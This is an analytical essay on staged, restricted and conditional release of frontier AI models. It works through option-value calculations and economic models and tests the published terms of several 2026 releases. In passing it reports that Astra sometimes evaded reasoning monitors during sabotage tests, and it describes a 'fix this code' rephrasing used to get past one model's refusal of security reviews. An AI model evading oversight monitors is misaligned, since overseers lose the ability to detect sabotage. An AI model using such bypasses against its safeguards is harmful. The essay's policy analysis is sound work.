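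Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to building on wild land. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguards are inadequate. Publishing now then has an expected gain of 4.5 per period, or 9 over two periods. But if research during the first period will show for certain whether the safeguards are adequate, a developer that waits can publish in the second period only if they are, and its expected gain is 9.5. Waiting is better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value. A developer that ignored the chance to learn would expect only 4.5 from waiting, so the quasi-option value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5.

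But releasing now is better than waiting if the developer hosts the model itself and can switch it off. It gains 4.5 on average in the first period and can withdraw the model if the research turns out badly, which brings the total to 14.

The case for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn about a model only by using it, waiting produces no information and loses its extra value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some standard conclusions change when partial development is possible. Both points apply to a staged rollout, which is a partial release and can produce evidence that waiting would not.

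### A two-period example

Suppose full release gains 10 per period if the safeguards are adequate and loses 100 if they are not. With a 20% chance that they are inadequate, full release loses 12 per period on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100). Withholding the model gains and loses nothing, so without more evidence the developer should withhold it.

The developer could instead release the model at 10% exposure in the first period. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, this stage costs 1.2 on average. Suppose it detects inadequate safeguards with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After an alarm, the developer withdraws the model. After a quiet stage, it releases the model to everyone, and the expected result of the second period is:

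0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *d*) × 100 = 8 − 20(1 − *d*)

After the cost of the first stage is subtracted, the plan is better than withholding when *d* exceeds 0.66. If *d* is 0.9, the plan gains 4.8.

An alarm helps only if the developer acts on it. If the developer does so with probability *r*, *d* × *r* must exceed 0.66. A stage with a *d* of 0.9 therefore needs an *r* above 0.73, and if *r* is below 0.66, even perfect detection is not enough. Medicines regulators have sometimes taken years to act on a failed trial, so a developer should not assume that *r* is close to 1. Deadlines and automatic defaults, set before the stage begins, would raise *r*.

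Tests that expose nobody are also an alternative to the stage. With the same *d*, a free laboratory test that takes one period has the same expected result in the second period and avoids the stage's loss of 1.2. The stage is better only if its *d* is more than 0.06 higher than the laboratory test's.

The developer can also run the laboratory test and the stage at the same time. If the test catches 70% of inadequate safeguards and the stage finds problems independently of it, adding the stage is worthwhile as long as its *d* is above 0.2. If the test catches 90%, the stage needs a *d* above 0.6, because fewer inadequate safeguards are left to find. If the test catches more than 94%, adding the stage is not worthwhile even if it finds every remaining one.

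The threshold of 0.66 depends heavily on the other numbers. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Changed assumption | *d* needed to beat withholding |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Chance of inadequate safeguards is 10% | 0.11 |
| Chance of inadequate safeguards is 30% | 0.84 |
| Gain from adequate safeguards is 20 | 0.22 |
| Loss from inadequate safeguards is 200 | 0.88 |
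| The stage wrongly raises an alarm 10% of the time | 0.70 |
| The developer acts on only 80% of alarms | 0.83 |
| The stage has 1% exposure | 0.61 |

The decision depends heavily on the initial chance that the safeguards are inadequate, which is also the number people are least likely to agree on. A developer who estimates 10% can justify a release stage that detects almost nothing, while a regulator who estimates 30% needs a stage that is very good at detecting problems. They could disagree about the release even if they agree about the benefits, the harms and the quality of the test.

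Making the stage smaller barely lowers the threshold, because the developer can save at most 1.2, the stage's entire cost, and a smaller stage will probably detect less.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have built more detailed models of how fast to release a risky technology. Their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. Firms in many sectors can switch to it, but some cannot switch back if the disaster happens. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence comes with time, however many people use the technology, so it looks safer the longer nothing goes wrong. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster once a disaster seems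 unlikely.

In one illustration, the chance of an eventual disaster is 20%, and the average time to a disaster, if one is coming, is 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

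The process is slow because years without a disaster provide little evidence. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, 20 such years lower the chance of a disaster from 20% only to about 8%. Skilled testers can find a universal jailbreak in hours, so 40 to 60 years is a poor guide to how long a developer should hold back a single AI model. Acemoglu and Lensman also caution that early use might help people learn, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

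Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only through use. In his model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of people exposed to it. If the release can be reversed, the best choice is to release to everyone or to no one, because a small release reveals too little about harm.

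Under Gans's assumption, the 10% stage in the two-period example has a *d* of only 0.1, far below the 0.66 it needs. Full release in the first period would reveal the truth for certain, but it would lose 12 on average and gain only 8 in the second period, so withholding would still be better. A third period would raise the total from −4 to +4 and make releasing to everyone at once the best choice.

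This is a good argument for releasing quickly when harm is visible, moderate and quick to stop, as with a chatbot that flatters its users. It is much weaker for cyberattacks. They are hard to trace to a model, so even a full release might not reveal the problem.

Gans also shows that a partial first stage can be best when release is irreversible. If the payoffs are the same as in the example but the chance of inadequate safeguards is 10%, the developer in his model should start by releasing to 45% of people. That gives a reasonable chance of discovering a problem, and if one is discovered, the other 55% are not exposed to it.

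Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn through use, but in their model the first users add the most to what is learned. The chance of learning rises with the number of users raised to a power α, which is less than 1. If full release is certain to reveal the truth, a stage with 10% of users has a 32% chance of revealing it when α is 0.5, and a 79% chance when α is 0.1. In the two-period example, the stage beats withholding only if α is below about 0.18, which means the first tenth of users would have to provide at least about two-thirds of the chance of discovery that full release would.

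Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-step policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it requires a test on a limited number of users, and then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. This resembles a conditional approval, except that the limit on users is part of the condition.

They prefer a limit on users to taxes or liability because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public and bear only part of the harm, and a limit works whatever the developer believes. Liability does not deter a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong. The regulator could tax expected harm and charge optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists.

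Guerreiro and colleagues argue that if release is irreversible, a test stage is of no use and the regulator should simply allow or forbid release. Gans only seems to disagree, because they use the word "irreversible" differently. In Gans's model, the developer cannot recall the technology from its first users but can still refuse to expand. For Guerreiro and colleagues, irreversible means that later decisions no longer matter. Their definition fits published weights better, since the first people to download a model can pass it on to everyone else.

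### Caps that the developer cannot lift

A regulator may also not know what the developer is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that works best in the worst case, whatever the developer learns. They arrive at a hard quota. The developer pays a fixed fee, can then expand without further charges up to a set level, and must stop there however confident it is.

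The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each time a stage passes without bad news, the developer becomes a little more confident and expands a little further. That confidence may justify each step by the developer's own standards, but the public, which bears more of the harm, would have stopped earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota the public's worst-case losses can grow without limit. They recommend letting the developer decide how far to expand below the quota because it will then stop early if it discovers a serious problem.

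The regulator can raise the quota, but only when its own beliefs change. In a staged rollout of an AI model, a developer's report that a stage passed without incident should therefore not be enough to allow the next stage. The regulator needs evidence it can assess for itself, such as results from outside testers.

In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. The rule that performs best in the worst case is now a speed limit, a cap on how far the developer can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Expanding slowly can also give people time to develop protections, for example by improving safeguards or repairing software.

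Among the rules that do equally well in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep later. This helps in practice because developers may ignore a strict rule if they expect the regulator to abandon it. However, a rule designed for the worst case may be too cautious in ordinary cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

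### Safe stages and informative stages

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that all households are identical, so the people in a test represent everyone who comes later. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a test, but the comparison is loose. Anthropic vetted Glasswing's members, and their behavior reveals little about what attackers would do. Vetting also makes a release stage safer, so a developer has to weigh that safety against the information it loses by vetting.

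The 10% stage in the example has an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 2, for an expected net loss of 1.2. If the developer picks users at random, and attacks by some of them give the stage a *d* of 0.9, the whole plan gains 4.8. If the developer instead vets the users and removes 95% of the attackers, and with them 95% of the loss, the first stage's expected loss falls to 0.1 and it has an expected net gain of 0.7.

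But *d* also falls, from 0.9 to about 0.11 if attacks arrive at random and there are 95% fewer of them. After a quiet stage, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is still about 18%, twice the level at which full release breaks even, so the developer should keep access restricted. This gains 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total, which is better than withholding the model but much worse than the 4.8 from the open stage. Vetted access can therefore be a good permanent arrangement even though it reveals little about whether the safeguards are adequate.

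The developer can avoid much of this trade-off by vetting its users and paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards, so that it doesn't have to rely on real attackers for evidence. If the testers detect inadequate safeguards 90% of the time, the plan gains 6.7, more than the open stage. Because the vetted stage is much safer, the testers need to catch only about 81% of inadequate safeguards to match an open stage that catches 90%.

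Red-teaming costs money, and nobody knows how its detection rate compares with that of real attacks. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss it but leave it out of their model for simplicity, so their results do not show when it could replace a test on users. For serious misuse, red-teaming is probably the better source of evidence, since a successful attack in a test harms nobody.

### Catastrophic losses

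If inadequate safeguards would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the 10% stage produces an average loss of 19.2. The developer can expect to gain at most 8 in the second period, so the plan is worse than withholding even if the stage detects every problem. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true of any loss above 440.

A smaller stage might still be worthwhile. At 1% exposure it would result in a loss of 1.92, but it would have to detect about 97% of inadequate safeguards, which is unlikely for a stage that small. Even a laboratory test that caused no loss would have to catch more than 96% before full release became worthwhile. For catastrophic risks, the realistic choice is usually between withholding the model and restricting it for a long time.

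These calculations also assume that a stage with 10% of the users causes 10% of the harm of a full release, but attackers may try harder than other people to get access. In the original example, with a loss of 100 and a *d* of 0.9, the plan is better than withholding the model only if the first stage causes less than 34% of the harm of a full release. A developer should measure exposure by who can use the model's dangerous functions as well as by the number of accounts.

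Uncertainty about the size of the loss is another reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage makes a longer delay worthwhile, even if the expected damage is small, because some firms that adopted the technology could not switch back. They treat a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, so someone who particularly wants to avoid disasters would wait even longer.

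### Rivals' releases

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer, but a real developer may expect a competitor to release a similar model. The developer then has to count only the benefits and harm that its own release adds. If the competitor's model would provide half of the benefits and cause half of the harm anyway, both sides of the calculation halve and the stage still needs a *d* of 0.66.

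A rival's model changes the answer when it affects the harm and benefit of the developer's release differently. Suppose the rival's safeguards are so weak that most attackers would use its model instead. The developer's release might then add a gain of 5 if the developer's safeguards are adequate and a loss of only 40 if they are not. A staged release would beat withholding if *d* is above 0.55. Full release without a stage would still lose 4 per period on average, so even a careless rival does not necessarily justify skipping the stage.

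The argument that a rival will release anyway is easy to abuse. Two developers might each release a model because they expect the other to, and together cause harm that neither would have caused alone. A rival's actual release is therefore a much better reason to go ahead than a predicted one.

A rival's release can also be a reason to wait, because the developer can learn from it at no risk to its own users. If one period of watching the rival would reveal 70% of the weaknesses in the developer's own safeguards, waiting has an expected gain of 2. The developer's own stage would then be the better choice only if its *d* were above 0.76. The developer can learn this way only if the two companies' safeguards are similar and the rival shares what it finds.

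### The benefits lost by waiting

In the two-period example, the laboratory test and the stage take equally long. A slower laboratory test would leave less time for full release. Suppose there are three periods, and a one-period stage with a *d* of 0.8 leaves two for full release. The plan gains 6.8. A laboratory test that takes two periods leaves one for full release, and it would have to catch 94% of inadequate safeguards to gain as much.

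When a model has a long useful life, losses during the stage matter less, but the stage must still be a good enough test. If full release would last ten periods instead of one, *d* must still be at least about 0.61. If *d* is below 0.6, a stage that reveals no problem leaves the chance of inadequate safeguards above 1 in 11, so each further period of full release loses more on average than it gains.

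If the potential benefits are large enough, the developer should compare the staged plan with immediate full release rather than with withholding the model. Suppose release would gain 30 per period if the safeguards are adequate. Full release then gains 4 per period on average, or 8 over two periods. The staged plan gives up most of the first period's benefits, but it still does better if *d* is above 0.18. Even a fairly weak test can be worth a short delay if the developer will act on the result.

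Some benefits, such as the defenders' head start, are available only for a short time. If early access for defenders would prevent attacks that cause 3 units of harm, the 10% stage has a net benefit of 1.8 units and is worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about the safeguards from it. The developer would still need a *d* above 0.6, from the stage or from other tests, before opening the model to everyone.

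## The argument that middle options only postpone the judgement

In the two-period example, a staged rollout beats withholding the model only if the first stage would reveal inadequate safeguards and the developer would then act on the result. A sceptic can doubt both conditions and argue that restricted access, staged rollouts and conditional approval mostly let a developer release a model while putting off deciding whether its safeguards are adequate.

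Critics of the 2026 releases have made parts of this argument, usually separately. Joined together, with the missing steps supplied, it runs as follows:

1. A middle option still requires an adequacy judgement, for a smaller group and a limited time.
2. The evidence it produces is often not the evidence that was missing.
3. Deadlines slip, and users and revenue make a provisional release hard to end.
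4. Having a middle option available lowers the bar for releasing the model at all.
5. When people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, no data will settle it.

If all of this is true, the developer still has to make the hard judgement, but later, with evidence that is not much better and under more pressure to say yes.

### A small release needs its own judgement

Restricting a model to vetted users reduces the risk, but someone still has to judge whether it reduces it enough. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe what that judgement would involve for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Finally, they scale the result by how exposed the model is, counting public access as 1.

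For a model with roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview, the researchers calculate that vetting and other controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year to the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. The figures are illustrative and rest on the researchers' own assumptions. One of these, the current cost of cybercrime, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the permitted exposure falls from about 7.5% to 0.75% across that range.

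Counting users cannot show that a developer meets such a target. Fifty organisations are a tiny fraction of the public, but one that employs a spy could account for far more than its share of the harm. Anterola and colleagues would want an auditor to check how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse and how easily intruders take over accounts. Anthropic gave none of these figures when it announced Project Glasswing in April. According to *The Day After Mythos*, members of a private Discord server got into Mythos Preview that month by using earlier leaks to guess where to send their requests.

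Some developers count a middle option as a safeguard without showing that it works. One company's framework lists staged release among its protective measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the framework at 25% for proof that those measures are sufficient, because the company does not explain in advance why it believes they are.

The premise is true, but it counts against middle options only if the smaller judgement is as hard as the larger one, and usually it is easier. Suppose a developer's estimate of the harm could be up to ten times too low. If the estimate for a public release is exactly at the acceptable limit, the true harm may be ten times the limit. If vetting brings the estimate down to a fiftieth of the limit, the true harm is at most a fifth of it, so the developer can be confident about the small release without a precise estimate. Vetting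 50 companies also relies on familiar tools such as contracts and audits, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a classifier will resist every jailbreak.

This confidence does not carry over to a larger group. Each time the developer admits more users, it uses up some of the margin and has to judge again whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Evidence about the wrong question

A developer releases a model provisionally because it does not know whether the model's safeguards are adequate, so the release should help it find out. Project Glasswing was hardly designed to do that. Anthropic promised a public report on lessons for defenders and the flaws they had fixed, and planned to refine its new safeguards on a less capable model.

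Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 in June because it had become more confident in the guardrails. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Most of that work could have gone ahead even if no outside company had been using Mythos Preview.

The GPT-5.6 preview had a different fault. OpenAI rightly asked whether the safeguards constrained misuse, but tried to find out partly by giving the model to about 20 approved companies that were unlikely to misuse it.

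A quiet period can also create false confidence. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access with China's zero-Covid policy. After the first lockdowns, people travelled freely within the country for two years. But Chinese vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA ones, and many elderly people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon worry that defenders will waste their head start. A developer could make the same mistake about its safeguards if it treated months without incident among vetted users as a reason to admit everyone.

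Better planning can avoid this problem, as EU medicines regulators showed by identifying what evidence was missing and asking for it. According to the European Medicines Agency, most of the studies required in the first ten years of conditional authorisation measured a different main outcome from the original trials. They usually included at least as many patients and followed them for longer.

Some doubts can also be resolved only through use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, notes that AI developers describe many of their pre-release tests as proxies and accept that a benchmark score is different from value in a real operation. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hospital or utility needs to learn how to supervise a new AI tool and fit it into its work without disrupting services. They would have staff keep control of critical decisions until the tool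 had proved reliable in real conditions. Starting small is the only way to get evidence on questions like these, so it does not avoid a judgement.

### Provisional releases that last

Companies have strong commercial reasons to widen a release, and US law gives them few reasons not to. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that California's law on frontier AI does not forbid releasing models with catastrophic risks and caps fines at $1 million per violation. The decision is therefore largely up to the companies, which face shareholder pressure and fierce competition. The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

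Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders might therefore want someone other than the company to make, or at least check, this kind of judgement, even though the timing does not show that the filing influenced the decision.

The published timetables gave no firm dates for widening access or ending it. OpenAI promised wider access to GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported Penn as saying there was no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 to more vetted users. In October, Anthropic announced that members of Project Glasswing, which it had started as an urgent response to a single model, would move into the top tier of a standing programme. The announcement gave no end date for their access. Anthropic had also planned from the start to charge partners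 once their free credits ran out, which removes one financial reason to end a restricted programme.

A full release is even harder to end than a provisional one. If OpenAI had found a serious fault during the GPT-5.6 preview, withdrawing the model would have disappointed about 20 customers, whereas two weeks later, after the full release, it would have disappointed all of them. Pressure from users and revenue therefore favours a provisional release over a full one. It counts against a provisional release only when the alternative is to withhold the model, because a developer can't lose customers over a model they never had.

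### A lower bar for release

A middle option lets a regulator with doubtful evidence say yes for now when it would otherwise have to refuse. The European Medicines Agency's review gives some support to this worry. Companies had asked for conditional authorisation at the outset for only 14 of the 30 drugs that received it in the first ten years. For the other 16, the idea came up while the agency's committee was assessing or re-examining the application. The agency reads this as companies' reluctance to propose conditional approval, but a sceptic could read it as a sign that the committee used the route to rescue applications it would otherwise have refused.

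The criteria specific to conditional approval, such as the value of early access, also seem to have excluded few drugs. Whenever the committee discussed conditional approval and rejected it, one reason was that the balance of benefit and risk was negative. The committee sometimes cited the other criteria as well.

On the other hand, this means the committee kept its basic requirement even when it had an easier option. It did not save itself much work either. Assessments took an average of 347 days, including pauses, when the company requested conditional approval at the start, and 423 days when the idea came up during the assessment. The average for all successful applications in 2015 was about 333 days. Difficult cases take longer, so these figures cannot show that standards stayed as high, but a committee that wanted to avoid a judgement would probably have finished sooner.

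Anthropic accepted overly broad blocking in Fable 5, instead of weaker protection, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", as Gizmodo quotes the company. The burden of the earlier release therefore fell largely on users rather than on possible victims of an attack.

Whether a middle option lowers the standard for release depends on what the developer would have done without it. Anthropic would probably have withheld Mythos Preview, so Project Glasswing created some risk along with its benefits. OpenAI wanted broad access to GPT-5.6, so for 13 days the preview reduced the number of people who could misuse the model.

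A strict default could stop safety standards from gradually slipping. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that a system not yet shown to be safe should get the narrowest access its risk tier permits, or move provisionally to the next tier up, until the developer supplies the evidence. A sceptic could still object that this allows some access to an unproven system, so the rule fully answers the worry only if the narrowest access can mean no access.

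### Disagreement that data cannot settle

The dispute over Fable 5 in June shows that knowing the facts may do little to settle whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris's account of how researchers bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers gave several models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused to do. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Willison agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to treat this as a dangerous jailbreak, since fixing security flaws is among the most important things a coding model does.

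According to CyberScoop, US officials reasoned that if American researchers could get round the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic answered that the researchers had only got past Fable 5's safeguards within their wide safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. The two sides could have agreed on every prompt and answer and still disagreed about the release. The officials thought the bypass showed that the safeguards could fail, whereas Anthropic thought a bypass mattered only if it gave attackers something new.

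Two weeks of tests on other models largely resolved the factual part of this dispute, but they could not show how much risk a government should tolerate from a bypass. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that governments still had no agreed standard for when to act.

A numerical limit involves the same choice, and no experiment could show which limit is right. Anterola and colleagues take their figure of $1 billion from state laws that apply it to a single incident, and use it as a rough benchmark for a year's harm. Halving the limit to $500 million halves the permitted exposure, to about 0.74% of public access.

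Yet people who disagree about the limit can still agree about a particular release. Suppose one official would accept expected harm of up to $1 billion a year and another only $100 million. They will disagree about a public release that they both expect to cause $300 million of harm a year. If restricting access cuts the exposure to a tenth, the expected harm falls to $30 million and both can approve. They don't need to settle which limit is right until the developer wants to expand access. This may be the best argument for middle options, because it holds even if the last premise is true.

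Putting off a moral question can also be reasonable if someone better placed will answer it later. A public body that has heard from the people at risk could set a limit with more authority than a company could in the week of a launch. The process in June was much less orderly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers for GPT-5.6 and the government gave feedback. It quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who described the government's use of its existing powers as "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the Fable 5 order, complained of a lack of consistent rules.

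RUSI does not object to tiers of access in themselves, but it asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. A developer can leave these questions about who makes the judgement unanswered for as long as the release is described as temporary.

### What waiting costs

A firm decision to withhold a model until the doubt is gone also does harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. Moussouris argued that suspending Fable 5 had harmed American cyber defence. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues more generally for getting such models to defenders quickly, through trusted access combined with an effective process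 for repairs.

Supporters of restricted access often accept that it postpones something, and see the delay as its purpose. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) includes control over access to leading models among the ways to give cyber defenders time to adapt. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, supports restricted access for the same reason.

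Postponing the judgement can make it less important. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag between the best models and open-weight ones at about eight months. If that is right, criminals can get a model with similar hacking ability and no effective safeguards after about eight months, so it then matters much less whether one company's safeguards can keep that ability from them. A developer that postpones the judgement for that long may find it largely unnecessary, provided that defenders have used the time to repair their software. This reasoning is much weaker for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent repair.

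Prolonging a restricted release also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restriction slows the spread of beneficial uses and makes it harder for outsiders to verify a developer's claims about its model. It also divides organisations that have access from those that do not. These drawbacks grow with every month of restriction, so even people who favour restriction as a way to gain time have a reason to want a date for it to end.

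### A test of the published terms

The replies to the sceptic work for some provisional releases and fail for others. A limited release can resolve a doubt if the developer designs it around that doubt, and it can buy time if someone has decided what the time is for. The terms published at the start should therefore state:

- which question is still open;
- what evidence would answer it, including what result would be good enough;
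- when the evidence is due;
- who will decide;
- what happens by default if the evidence or the decision does not arrive.

If these are missing, no one has to return to the judgement. The test is a tool for analysis rather than an established standard, though some proposals come close to it. *SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling high-impact generative AI, requires a signed record for each release, including open findings, accepted risks, the approvers' roles, an expiry date and a way to roll the release back. If any check fails, the model stays offline.

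The table applies the test to four AI releases and to an EU conditional marketing authorisation, using the terms the companies and regulators published at the time.

| Release | Open question | Evidence | Date | Decider | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 7 | Partly: can Anthropic build strong enough safeguards? | Trial of new safeguards on another model, with no pass mark | 90 days, but only for a report on lessons and repairs | Anthropic, by implication | Access stays restricted |
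| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | Yes: do the safeguards constrain misuse and allow normal work? | Further testing and user feedback, with no pass mark | "Coming weeks" | Unclear: OpenAI, with government involvement | Access widens |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 1–3 | None for general release; some about monitoring | None specified | "Coming days" for most paying users; none for advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | General access widens; cyber access stays limited |
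| Return of Fable 5, June 30 | Partly: how severe is a new jailbreak? | Four draft criteria, with no thresholds | None | Anthropic; none named for a new government order | Access continues |
| EU conditional authorisation | Yes, for each required study | Yes, in the specific obligations | Yes, for each obligation | European Commission, advised by the agency's committee | Lapses after a year unless the company applies for renewal |

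Of the AI releases, the GPT-5.6 preview comes closest to mere postponement. Roytburg and Nolan report that human testers were to have two more weeks with the model, but OpenAI's published terms did not require anyone to determine whether the safeguards were adequate before access widened. OpenAI did reassess the safeguards in July, using a standard it chose itself.

Mythos Preview also had no set standard or deadline for its safeguards to meet, but the default was safer for the public because the model would have stayed restricted if Anthropic had never decided whether the safeguards were adequate. The missing deadline instead harmed the defenders without access.

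OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for general release, so the model's empty cells are less damaging than they look. The test reveals more about Astra's monitoring. On the day of release, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company checks for signs of misbehaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI promised to keep investigating but gave no date and named no finding that would lead it to restrict the model.

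Fable 5 returned as a full release, accompanied by promises. With its criteria for scoring jailbreaks, Anthropic began to define what evidence matters, but the June version set no score at which the company would withdraw the model again.

The EU authorisation meets all five parts of the test, yet regulators kept Translarna on the market for more than eight years after their committee found that the required study had not confirmed its benefit. Good terms cannot make a reluctant decision-maker act, but they let outsiders see that a decision is late, which is impossible when the only published date is "the coming weeks". They also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, but they identify who is accountable for that decision.

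AI companies can write terms this complete. In August, OpenAI described a rule for its own research, under which an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In a few sentences, the rule sets out the question, the evidence, the time limit, who decides, and a default of stopping. Such a rule is probably easier to adopt for research than for a product on sale, because pausing a training run does not disrupt customers.
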